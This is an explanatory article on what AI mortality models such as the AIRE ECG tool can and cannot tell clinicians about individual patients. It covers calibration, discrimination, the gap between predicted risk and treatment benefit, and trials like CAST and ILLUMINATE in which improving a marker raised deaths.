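# AI mortality predictions and the treatment of individual patients

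## What does an AI mortality model tell a doctor about one patient?

A mortality model is a statistical or AI model that estimates a person's chance of dying within a stated period, such as 30 days, one year or ten years. Doctors have used simple versions for decades. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues, 2026) describes the Seattle Heart Failure Model of 2006 as the most widely used of these for heart failure. Newer models use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records that no researcher specified first. Their inputs can include whole health records, scans, heart tracings and photographs of the face.

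Hospitals are interested in AI mortality models because a doctor who knows which patients are likely to die might be able to prevent some of the deaths. A model forecasts a patient's chance of death, but the forecast does not by itself show which treatment would lower that chance, or whether any would.

### How developers build a mortality model

Developers start with past patients whose outcomes they know. For each patient, they choose a moment, such as the day of a blood test or a hospital admission, and use what the record held at that moment as the model's inputs. They also note whether the patient died within a chosen period, called the time horizon. The model's output is the predicted risk, its estimate of a patient's chance of dying within that period.

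Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions fit the known outcomes as well as possible. A common measure of misfit is a penalty of −ln(p) for a patient with predicted risk p who died, and −ln(1 − p) for one who lived. Suppose 100 patients have identical inputs and 12 of them died within a year. The average penalty for this group is 0.40 if the model predicts a 5% risk, 0.37 if it predicts 12%, and 0.46 if it predicts 30%. The penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the group's death rate, so training pushes the prediction towards that rate. The developers then check the model on patients kept out of the training data and, ideally, on patients from other hospitals.

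AIRE (AI-ECG risk estimator), for example, estimates a patient's risk of death from a single electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that takes about ten seconds. A team at Imperial College London trained and first tested it on 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested it on groups of patients and volunteers in the United States, Brazil and the United Kingdom (Sau, Pastika and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*).

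AIRE outputs a survival curve, which shows a patient's predicted chance of still being alive at different times after the ECG. It uses a discrete-time survival model, which divides the years after the ECG into intervals and estimates the chance that a patient who is alive at the start of each interval dies before it ends. If those chances were 5%, 5% and 10% for the first three years, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, and the predicted risk of death within three years would be about 19%. This design also lets developers use data from patients whose follow-up ended early, so a patient last seen alive by the hospital after two years still contributes two years of information.

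### What "a 12% risk of death within a year" means

When a model gives a 74-year-old woman a 12% risk of death within a year, the 12% is the death rate among past people whose recorded characteristics resembled hers. If the model is sound, about 12 of every 100 such people died within the year. Her doctor cannot tell from this figure whether she will die or survive that year.

Statisticians call the comparison group a reference class, and every patient belongs to many. If 120 of 1,000 people with ECGs like hers died, a model that uses only the ECG would put her risk of death at 12%. If 200 of those 1,000 people had kidney disease, and 80 of them died compared with 40 of the other 800, a model that also uses kidney function would put her risk at 40% with the disease or 5% without it. Each figure is a correct death rate for its group, and which one the doctor sees depends on what the developers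 happened to record.

A second test can move a patient into a different risk group within hours. *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* covers people who had one ECG on arrival and another before discharge. Of those classed as medium or high risk both times, 3.3% died within 90 days, compared with 0.5% of those who moved from medium or high risk to low.

Sometimes the reference class is unclear. Aerts and colleagues reviewed 56 publications on models that predict death in heart failure, with time horizons from one month to five years. In 64% of them, the type of heart failure was undefined or did not match the established categories. Only 23% reported a test on patients from another hospital or group. A doctor using one of these models may have no good way to judge whether a patient resembles the people whose data were used to build it.

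The death rate also depends on the care those people received. *Using AI-ECG to Stratify Long-Term Mortality Risk and Prognosis in TAVR Patients* followed 251 people after a catheter procedure that replaces the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. Within three years, 24 of the 39 patients in the model's high-risk group had died (61.5%), compared with 35 of the 212 in the low-risk group (16.5%). The difference is large, but 15 of the high-risk patients were still alive. All 251 patients had the procedure, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many would have died without it.

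### Discrimination, calibration and thresholds

Developers usually report accuracy as discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive. The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with predicted risks of 30% and 10% died, and three with predicted risks of 20%, 8% and 5% survived, there are six pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

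For survival curves, researchers often use a similar measure, the C-index, which also takes account of who died first. Sau and colleagues reported a C-index of 0.775 for AIRE's predictions of death from any cause in the Boston data, and between 0.638 and 0.773 elsewhere. In Imperial's announcement of the work, *AI model can predict health risks, including early death, from ECGs*, Rey wrote that AIRE correctly identified the risk of death "in 78% of cases". The 78% is almost certainly the C-index, which means that in about 78% of comparable pairs of patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of patients who get a correct forecast.

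Such scores are also hard to compare across models. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* lists a C-index of 0.891 for a Taiwanese ECG model and 0.832 for AIRE in predicting deaths from heart and circulatory disease. But the Taiwanese model predicted deaths within one year, while the AIRE patients had an average follow-up of more than five years.

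Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 12%, about 24 of them should die within the period. If 48 die, the model is badly calibrated, and a doctor who quotes the 12% figure understates the risk by half. A model can be badly calibrated even if its discrimination is good. Halving every predicted risk in the five-patient example would not change the ranking, so the AUC would still be 0.83. The headline figures for AIRE all measure ranking, so a doctor who wants to give a patient a percentage also needs evidence of calibration.

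A decision threshold is the predicted risk above which a clinician takes some action, such as calling a specialist. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 will die within a year, a model with a 10% threshold might flag 200 people, including 35 of the 50. Raising the threshold to 30% might cut the list to 40 people, including 16 of the 50, and miss the other 34. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed death, which the model does not estimate.

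Where deaths are rare, even a model with good discrimination flags mostly people who will live. The emergency department model had an AUC of 0.786 for predicting death within 90 days from the first ECG, but 2.1% of the patients it flagged died in that time.

### Risk under current care, potential risk and treatment effect

Suppose the 74-year-old woman has a narrowed aortic valve and her doctor is considering replacing it. Three quantities matter to the decision, and the model estimates only the first.

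The 12% is her risk under current care, which is her chance of death if doctors treat her as they treated similar patients in the data the model learned from. A potential risk is her chance of death if she were given, or not given, a particular treatment, so she has one with the new valve and another without it. The treatment effect is the difference between the two.

Suppose that three quarters of the similar patients in the data had the valve replaced and that, for simplicity, chance alone determined who did. The 12% is then a weighted average of the risk with replacement and the risk without it, and very different pairs of risks can produce the same average. The figures below are invented.

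| Potential risk with a new valve | Potential risk without it | Treatment effect | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 24% | 16 points lower with the valve | 12% |
| 12% | 12% | None | 12% |
| 14% | 6% | 8 points higher with the valve | 12% |

In the first case she should probably have the operation, and in the last she should avoid it. The model gives the same output in all three cases, and improving its AUC or calibration would not distinguish them. In real records, doctors choose who gets a new valve, often based partly on who seems strong enough, rather than assigning it at random. This makes the two potential risks even harder to estimate from the data.

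In Rey's account of AIRE, the researchers suggested that some of the model's errors could reflect factors that could not have been in its data, including "subsequent treatment of the patient". If a patient with a high predicted risk receives good treatment and survives, the prediction counts as an error in the accuracy figures, even though the patient had the best possible result.

### Is AIRE "actionable"?

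Sau and colleagues wrote that earlier ECG models lacked "actionability at an individual patient level", and they describe AIRE as actionable. They have some grounds for this, because a survival curve distinguishes a patient in danger this month from one in danger over ten years, and the two need different responses. The team also trained versions of AIRE for particular conditions that doctors know how to treat. In the Boston data, the C-index was 0.787 for future heart failure, 0.760 for dangerous rhythms of the heart's lower chambers, and 0.696 for disease of the arteries. A warning of future heart failure tells a doctor much more about what to look for than a high predicted risk of death from any cause, especially as Arunashis Sau, who led the research, told Rey that the ECG also carries traces of diabetes and of kidney and liver disease.

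Even so, "actionable" here means that a doctor could act on the prediction. The study compared predictions with outcomes and did not test whether acting on a prediction lowers anyone's risk. Fu Siong Ng, its senior author, told Rey that the next step was to "test whether using these models can actually improve patient outcomes".

That test has been delayed. In October 2024 Ng spoke of "three or four different studies" in hospitals from the middle of 2025, according to The National's *Britain's NHS to trial superhuman AI system that predicts early death risk* (2024). Imperial College London's *AI can identify hidden heart valve defects from a patient’s ECG* later gave the date as late 2025. A study led by Ng began on 4 November 2025 and should finish in May 2027, according to WhichTrial's *Prospective Evaluation of AI-ECG for SHD Detection*, but it addresses a different question. FindATrial's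 *AI analysis of ECGs to detect structural heart disease* describes it as an observational study of how accurately AI models detect undiagnosed heart failure, valve disease and high blood pressure in the lungs among an estimated 590 adults.

The testing was under way in London and Bristol in September 2026, and the team thought routine use could be two years away, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026). The researchers have also founded a company, Cardiovolt.ai, whose initial focus is diagnosis, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Superhuman AI-powered ECGs move a step closer to clinical use*. Diagnosis is arguably a more practical goal than predicting death, because an ultrasound scan can confirm or rule out a suspected valve defect within days. By early December 2026, no trial appears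 to have reported results from using AIRE's predicted risks of death to guide treatment.

### Four uses of a predicted risk

The evidence a hospital needs depends on how it plans to use the prediction. The most common plan is to treat high-risk patients more. This requires evidence of a treatment effect in the people whom the tool newly flags, preferably from a randomised trial such as *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), which sent doctors warnings about high-risk hospital patients. CaRi-Heart, an AI tool that looks for inflammation around the heart's arteries in CT scans, was recommended for NHS use in England on 2 December 2026. In a pilot study, about half of more than 1,600 participants started a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) or took a higher dose after the analysis, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking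 AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. This shows that doctors changed their prescriptions, but the claim that the tool could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths among people who have the scan comes from modelling by the Oxford team.

A hospital might also want to treat some patients less. Of the emergency patients whom the ECG model classed as low risk on arrival, 99.7% were alive 90 days later. Some may have survived because of the care they received in the emergency department, so this figure does not measure the risk of sending such patients straight home without that care. Nor does a very high predicted risk show that treatment is pointless, since a patient can be in great danger and still have much to gain from it.

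In the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, Ng said that patients often wait several months for a heart ultrasound and that AI could move the most urgent up the queue. A hospital can use a poorly calibrated model to order the queue, because only the ranking matters, but it also needs to know how much waiting would harm each patient. Suppose one patient's risk is 30% whether the scan takes place this week or in three months, and another's rises from 10% to 15% with the delay. The earlier appointment does more good for the second patient, but ranking by predicted risk would give it to the first.

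The fourth use is to open a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about prognosis, goals and wishes for care. A doctor can begin one without an estimate of treatment effect, because the prognosis is itself the subject. But calibration matters a great deal, as does a time horizon that is meaningful to the patient. The threshold also needs thought. At the emergency model's setting, about 98 of every 100 conversations would be with people who would live at least another 90 days. Accuracy figures also don't measure whether the conversations lead to care that patients prefer.

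## Does a higher risk of death mean a larger benefit from treatment?

Doctors often treat the patients at highest risk first because they assume those patients have the most to gain. This is roughly true for many treatments, but not when the patients at highest risk are dying of something the treatment can't prevent. Doctors can't tell from a predicted risk of death alone whether this is the case.

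### A formula for benefit

Let x stand for everything recorded about a patient. Write r0(x) for the patient's potential risk of death without a treatment and r1(x) for the potential risk with it. The benefit is the difference:

b(x) = r0(x) − r1(x)

If r0 is 24% and r1 is 8%, the benefit is 16 percentage points, and treating 100 such patients would prevent about 16 deaths within the period. A negative benefit means the treatment causes more deaths than it prevents. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two potential risks are more informative than the difference alone. A fall from 96% to 80% is also a benefit of 16 points, but a patient might feel very differently about a hard treatment that still left an 80% chance of death.

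An ordinary mortality model estimates neither r0 nor r1. Suppose that a share e(x) of similar patients in the data received the treatment, and that chance alone decided which of them did. The predicted risk is then

m(x) = e(x) × r1(x) + [1 − e(x)] × r0(x)

The weights in this average come from how past patients were treated. The 74-year-old woman with a narrowed aortic valve had a potential risk of 24% without a new valve and 8% with one. Her predicted risk was 12% because three quarters of similar patients got a new valve. If only a quarter had, her predicted risk would be 20%, but the operation would still lower her risk by 16 percentage points.

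Past treatment decisions can also lead a model to rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose another patient's risk of death would be 16% without the valve and 14% with it, and the hospital operated on half of the patients like him. His predicted risk is 15%, so he ranks above a woman with a predicted risk of 12%, even though the valve would reduce her risk by eight times as much.

### When treating the riskiest first is right

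Even a perfect estimate of r0 may not show which patients will benefit most from treatment. The invented figures below describe two treatments, each offered to two patients whose risks of death without treatment are 40% and 12%.

| Treatment | Risk without it | Risk with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts every risk by a quarter | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Cuts every risk by a quarter | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
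| Helps the lower-risk patient more | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Helps the lower-risk patient more | 12% | 6% | 6 points |

With 100 patients of each kind and enough treatment for 100 people, a treatment that cuts every risk by a quarter prevents 10 deaths if it goes to the patients at 40% and 3 if it goes to the patients at 12%. The other treatment prevents 2 deaths if it goes to the patients at 40% and 6 if it goes to the patients at 12%. A doctor who ranks patients by r0 treats the patients at 40% in both cases.

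The benefit also equals k(x) × r0(x), where k(x) is the relative risk reduction, the fraction of the untreated risk that the treatment removes. If k is the same for everyone, benefit is proportional to risk. A higher-risk patient benefits less than a lower-risk one only if k falls by a larger factor than risk rises. Here the treatment halves the lower-risk patient's risk from 12% to 6%, so the patient at 40% would benefit more if their k were above 15%, but in the table it is 5%.

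One reason k can fall so far is that people die of different things. Suppose a heart drug halves the risk of death from heart disease and has no effect on other deaths. The patient at 12% has only heart disease. The patient at 40% has advanced cancer, which accounts for 36 of the 40 points, and a 4% risk of dying from heart disease. The drug removes 6 points from the first patient's risk and 2 from the second's. A model that predicted only deaths from heart disease would have ranked the two patients correctly by how much the drug helps them. AIRE's main output is the risk of death from any cause, which includes deaths that a given treatment couldn't prevent.

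The disease may also be too far advanced for even the right treatment to work, and the treatment itself can kill. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter but causes fatal bleeding in 2% of patients. The chance of survival then rises by 8 percentage points for a patient with a 40% risk of death and by 1 point for a patient with a 12% risk, but falls by 1 point for a patient with a 4% risk. If the risk of bleeding is the same for everyone, this is a reason to favour high-risk patients. But frail patients may well bleed more often, which would shrink or reverse the advantage of treating those at high risk.

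### What trials have found about risk and benefit

Randomised trials are the best place to check whether patients at higher risk benefit more, because treatment is assigned at random. The Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement, published in 2020 by an expert panel funded by the US Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, is a guide to finding out which patients in a trial benefited more than others.

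Trials have traditionally compared subgroups defined by one characteristic at a time, such as men and women. But every patient belongs to many subgroups. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applies the PATH approach to a stroke trial, notes that risk variables often cluster in the same patients. The PATH Statement describes two alternatives. In risk modelling, researchers use patients' characteristics to predict their risk of the outcome the trial measured, divide them into groups by predicted risk, such as quarters, and compare treated with untreated patients within each group. In effect modelling, they estimate b(x) directly from the characteristics.

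The panel recommended risk modelling whenever a trial shows that the treatment works overall. It expected the absolute benefit to grow with risk, as it does when a treatment cuts every patient's risk by a quarter. This pattern is known as risk magnification. The panel reserved effect modelling mainly for cases where researchers already knew or strongly suspected which patient characteristics change the treatment's effect.

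Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH Statement and covered 162 trials. The reports contained 31 analyses based on risk, of which 23 were reported to show that some patients gained more than others. In 13 of the 23, the relative effect was about the same for everyone and the absolute benefit rose with risk. In another five, the relative effect was also larger at higher risk. In the other five, the patients at highest risk did not gain the most. The relative benefit appeared only in the middle of the risk range in three of these, and only among the patients at lowest risk in two.

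The trials below, all from the review, show how much the pattern can vary.

| Treatment | Outcome | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated care for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | Death from any cause | Mostly the quarter at highest risk |
| Apixaban, a blood thinner, for people with cancer | Blood clots | The third of patients with a risk of 8% or more |
| Implanted defibrillator for heart failure | Death from any cause | Mostly patients in the middle of the risk range |
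| Vitamin A for extremely premature babies | Chronic lung disease | The half at lower risk, with no sign of benefit in the highest quarter |
| High-dose heparin, a blood thinner, for people in hospital with COVID-19 | Survival and days without organ support | The 60% at lower risk, with apparent harm in the top 30% |

Selby and colleagues noticed that the benefit disappeared among patients with the highest risk scores in three trials where the outcome was especially common, affecting 27% to 61% of participants. They suggest that these scores reflected irreversible disease or competing causes of the outcome. This matters for mortality models because hospitals tend to use them to identify the patients at highest risk.

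The review probably makes risk modelling look somewhat better than it is. Two of its four authors were closely involved with the PATH Statement, the search covered only reports that cited it, and researchers are less likely to publish null results. Even so, risk magnification has a simple mathematical basis, and benefit rose with risk in 18 of the 23 analyses.

However, this result doesn't automatically apply to a general mortality model. The PATH approach uses the risk of the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent, in patients who were eligible for the trial, after the trial has shown an overall benefit. A predicted risk of death from any cause, in everyone who has an ECG, can't be assumed to meet any of these conditions, so a hospital would need to check them for the treatment in question.

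### Selecting patients by estimated benefit

If the goal is benefit, it seems natural to treat the patients with the highest estimated benefit. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) compared this with selecting patients by risk for blood pressure treatment. It pooled 10,672 participants from two trials, SPRINT, in people without diabetes, and ACCORD-BP, in people with diabetes. Both trials randomly assigned participants to a target of under 120 or under 140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings.

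The team estimated how much the lower target would reduce each person's chance of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within three years. They used a causal forest, a large set of decision trees that split people into groups with different treatment effects. They then compared treating everyone with an estimated benefit above zero (the "high-benefit" rule) with treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 (the "high-risk" rule).

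The lower target reduced events by an estimated 9.36 percentage points among people selected by the high-benefit rule and 1.65 points among those selected by the high-risk rule, which used blood pressure. Doctors would therefore need to treat 11 people to prevent one event under the high-benefit rule and 61 under the high-risk rule. Blood pressure is a crude measure of risk, so the team also tried selecting people with a 10-year cardiovascular risk of at least 20% on the Framingham score, a standard risk calculator, but the estimated reduction was only 2.23 points. The people the forest predicted would not benefit had a higher median Framingham risk than the others (27.3% compared with 21.7%).

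The 9.36-point figure is hard to reconcile with the trials' overall results. Over three years, 9.3% of people with the standard target had an event, compared with 7.7% of those with the lower one, a difference of 1.6 points. The high-benefit rule selected about 80% of all participants. If the lower target cut their risk by 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the remaining 20% by roughly 30 points for the average to come out at 1.6. More intensive blood pressure treatment is very unlikely to cause that much harm. The team tried to avoid inflated estimates by using trees grown on other participants to estimate each person's benefit, but the result still looks much too large. They wrote that it needed validation in future research.

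A separate analysis of the same two trials reached a different conclusion. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, designed a test that works for any ranking of patients, whether by risk, by estimated benefit or by a doctor's rule of thumb. For the top-ranked fraction u of patients, it calculates

TOC(u) = average benefit in the top fraction u − average benefit in everyone

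TOC is short for "targeting operator characteristic". If the top fifth of patients gain 4 points on average and all patients gain 1.6, then TOC(0.2) is 2.4 points. Averaging TOC(u) over every value of u gives a single score for the ranking, which is zero if the ranking is unrelated to benefit. In the blood pressure trials, neither ranking by risk nor ranking by estimated benefit scored significantly above zero. The method found clear differences in a large advertising trial, so it can detect them when there are enough data. The blood pressure trials may have been too small, or the benefit may have been similar across patients.

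Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it is a difference between two groups. Suppose 9% of 2,000 similar patients have an event. The margin of error on their risk is about 1.3 percentage points either way. If half of the patients were treated, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the average benefit in the blood pressure trials. Researchers can also train a risk model on millions of ordinary health records, while estimates of benefit usually depend on trials with a few thousand participants. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that a risk score may therefore be the better guide in practice when benefit rises with risk.

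Broader evidence supports some caution about selecting patients by predicted benefit. Selby and colleagues judged 20 of the 23 claims from risk models to be credible (87%), but only 10 of the 31 claims from effect models (32%). One algorithm's findings changed when the researchers altered the random numbers used to start it. Nine of the 10 credible effect models had passed a test on patients from outside the original data, which suggests asking for this test when judging an effect model.

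Seven reports used both methods on the same trials, and effect modelling added something new in only one, a study of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The benefit in that study depended heavily on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, which the risk model left out. Nearly half of the patients had lower levels of the marker and no predicted benefit from the drugs, although the trials showed a strong benefit overall. A risk model can't detect a difference like this if the marker has little to do with risk.

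Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, still argues that medicine should move towards selecting patients by benefit, and gives a good reason that doesn't depend on the 9.36-point estimate. Ranking by risk gives priority to some patients who have little to gain from the usual treatment, whereas an estimate of benefit could prompt their doctors to look for an alternative. Inoue also cites research on British and Japanese volunteers in which the extra disease risk associated with obesity or smoking was mostly no larger, and sometimes smaller, in people at high genetic risk. That research compared people's habits and did not test a treatment, so it is only weak evidence about who would gain from losing weight or giving up smoking.

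For now, if trials have shown that a treatment works, a hospital can probably choose whom to treat more reliably by predicting each patient's risk of the outcome it is meant to prevent than by using an untested estimate of each patient's benefit.

### When risk alone can settle a decision

A very low untreated risk can be enough to rule out a treatment. Since r1 can't be less than zero, b(x) can't be more than r0(x). If a patient's risk of death without a drug is 0.5%, even a perfect drug would lower it by only 0.5 percentage points, and a 1% chance of serious harm might well outweigh that. In two trials of men with localised prostate cancer, surgery to remove the prostate cut the rate of death from the disease by about 45%. But Selby and colleagues report an estimate that, for the quarter of today's patients at lowest risk, this amounts to about 0.2 percentage points over 15 years. A high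 untreated risk isn't enough to justify a treatment, because it raises the maximum possible benefit without showing that the treatment provides any.

This argument requires an estimate of r0, the risk without treatment, but an ordinary model may predict a low risk because many similar patients were treated. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of death for a patient, and 90% of similar patients in the data had the treatment. If none of the treated patients died, the untreated risk would be 20%. The same problem affects QRISK3, a calculator that British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 years, but its developers did not account for people in the data who began taking statins during that time. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a person may get a low score because similar people later started treatment.

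The predicted outcome and time horizon also have to match what the treatment is for. A low risk of death within one year is no reason to refuse a drug that prevents disabling strokes, or one that saves lives mainly after ten years. The doctor also needs some idea of the treatment's harms and costs, since a cheap and very safe treatment can be worth having even if its benefit is tiny.

Risk can also settle a decision when the treatment isn't meant to prolong life. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first decision depends on whether dancing causes rain, but the second requires only a forecast, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather and is useful only if it rains. They call decisions like the umbrella one prediction policy problems.

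Their medical example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, but patients later have less pain and move more easily, sometimes for years. A patient who dies soon after surgery goes through the pain and recovery for little benefit. The decision therefore depends partly on whether the patient will live long enough to benefit, which a mortality model can help estimate.

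Write m for the chance of dying before the benefits arrive, V for what the operation is worth to a patient who lives to enjoy them, and C for the burden of surgery and recovery. The operation is worth having if

(1 − m) × V > C

If a patient thinks the burden of the operation is a quarter as large as the eventual gain, the operation is worthwhile only if the chance of living long enough to benefit is above 25%. It would be worthwhile for a patient with a 40% risk of dying in that time, but not for one with a 90% risk.

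This reasoning assumes that the operation has little effect on survival, so that r0 and r1 are nearly equal. That may be reasonable for most people having a hip replaced, but surgery is more dangerous for the very frail, and for them the doctor needs to know r1 in particular. A model trained on past operations estimates r1 only for the sort of people surgeons chose to operate on. Van Geloven and colleagues raise this concern about EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. One suggested use was to help decide whether to operate, but its developers used data only from people who had the surgery.

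The formula also depends on V, which a mortality model does not estimate. Someone who can barely walk has more to gain from a new hip than someone with mild pain, and might reasonably accept a higher risk of death to get one.

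## Which risk factors can a clinician change to lower the risk?

To lower a patient's risk of death, a clinician has to change one of its causes, and many inputs to mortality models either aren't causes or can't be changed. *Toward practical screening of mortality risk* (Lin, Lin and Chuang, 2026) examined 134 characteristics of 9,957 Americans aged 40 or over, 13% of whom died within five years. Its final model uses only five: age, sex, physical activity, and blood levels of troponin T and NT-proBNP, two proteins that rise when the heart is damaged or strained.

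Of the five risk factors, physical activity looks like the best target for the "timely intervention" that the team hopes screening will enable, although some of the inactive people were probably inactive because they were already ill. A doctor can't change a patient's age, and the two proteins are mainly signs of heart trouble, so removing them from the blood would probably not help the heart.

### From risk marker to modifiable risk factor

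A risk marker is a characteristic associated with a higher or lower risk of death, whether or not it affects that risk. Grey hair is a risk marker because older people have more of it, but dyeing it does not lower the risk. A cause is something that would have changed the risk if it had been different. Doctors cannot change some causes, such as most inherited gene variants that weaken the heart muscle.

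Even a cause that doctors can change may be the wrong target for a particular patient. The treatment may have dangerous side effects or work too slowly, or the patient may be dying of something else. In *Evaluation of Time to Benefit of Statins*, Yourman and colleagues (2021) pooled eight trials in people aged 50 to 75 without known cardiovascular disease and estimated that 100 people need to take a statin for about two and a half years to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event. A patient who is likely to die of cancer within six months has almost nothing to gain from starting one.

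A modifiable risk factor is therefore a cause of death that an available intervention can change, so that this patient's risk falls in time to matter. The benefit b(x) must be above zero for a particular intervention a within a time horizon t. If ra is the potential risk with that intervention, the test is whether

r0(x, t) − ra(x, t) > 0

The formula does not include the risk marker's level after treatment, so a better marker level is not enough to pass the test.

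A treatment can affect survival by several routes. Suppose a drug improves a marker, which lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points, but also damages the heart, which raises the risk by 3 points. The patient's test results improve, but the risk of death is 1 point higher. If the marker isn't a cause of death, improving it doesn't lower the risk, and the drug raises the risk by the full 3 points.

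### Six common inputs

The table applies this test to six characteristics that mortality models often use.

| Input | Can a clinician change it? | Does changing it lower the risk of death? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Does not apply |
| Previous hospital admission | No, because it is in the past | Does not apply, but the illness behind it may be treatable |
| Smoking | Often, with advice and medicines | Yes, mostly over years |
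| High blood pressure | Usually, with drugs | Yes, for many patients |
| Low albumin, a blood protein | Yes, with an infusion | Not in a large trial in severe sepsis |
| Frailty | Partly, for example with exercise | Unproven, though exercise can preserve mobility |

*The Effects of a Smoking Cessation Intervention on 14.5-Year Mortality* (Anthonisen and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomised trial of 5,887 smokers with early lung disease. About 8.8 per 1,000 died each year among those offered a programme to help them stop smoking, compared with 10.4 per 1,000 among those given usual care. Most people in the programme kept smoking or relapsed, so the benefit to those who stopped was probably much larger.

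Low albumin strongly predicts death because inflammation, liver disease and poor nutrition all reduce it. *Albumin Replacement in Patients with Severe Sepsis or Septic Shock* (Caironi et al., 2014) tested whether raising albumin helps. About half of the 1,818 patients received enough albumin to keep their level above a target. After 28 days, 31.8% of these patients had died, compared with 32.0% of the others.

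For frailty, the LIFE study (2014) assigned 1,635 inactive people aged 70 to 89 to an exercise programme or to health education. Over about two and a half years, 30.1% of the exercise group lost the ability to walk 400 metres, compared with 35.5% of the health education group. Slightly more of the exercise group died (5.9% compared with 5.1%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Exercise may be worth recommending to a frail patient, but a doctor shouldn't promise that it will lower a predicted risk of death.

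The same input can also belong in different rows for different patients. High blood pressure in a healthy 60-year-old is a cause of future strokes. In a patient with sepsis, low blood pressure signals danger, and the urgent task is to treat the infection as well as the pressure.

A characteristic's importance in a model is a poor guide to whether it is worth changing. *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI* (Yan, 2025) predicted deaths among people over 50 in three long-running studies of ageing. In the American study, a model that used only age and gender had an AUC of 0.790. Adding 59 other characteristics, including smoking, exercise and income, raised it to 0.820.

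Smoking can be a major risk even when it is a weak predictor of death. If every patient in a clinic smoked, smoking would not help predict which of them would die, but all of them would have good reason to stop. Current smoking was among the leading predictors in Yan's data from continental Europe but not in the American data, although cigarettes are very unlikely to be safer in the United States.

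### Trials in which improving a marker led to more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a risk factor for sudden death, and they often prescribed drugs to suppress them (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Researchers tested this practice in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Before randomizing patients, the investigators tried the drugs on each one and kept only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so everyone in the main trial had a risk factor that responded to treatment.

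After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent arrhythmia, but it killed 43 patients taking them and 16 taking the placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, and they stopped a third, moricizine, in August 1991 because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

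The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality. A mortality model that counted extra heartbeats would probably have predicted a lower risk for the trial's patients once they were on the drugs that suppressed those beats, although their real risk more than doubled.

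The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. The investigators gave 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk atorvastatin, a statin, and gave half of them torcetrapib as well. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that after a year torcetrapib had raised HDL by 34 mg/dL and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by about 21 mg/dL.

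Both changes looked beneficial, but the investigators stopped the trial early, after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then, 93 of the 7,533 people on torcetrapib had died (1.2%), compared with 59 of the 7,534 on atorvastatin alone (0.8%).

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, which could have caused the deaths. However, patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mmHg or less died more often (1.5%) than those with a larger rise (0.9%). Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison doesn't rule out blood pressure as the cause, which remains unknown.

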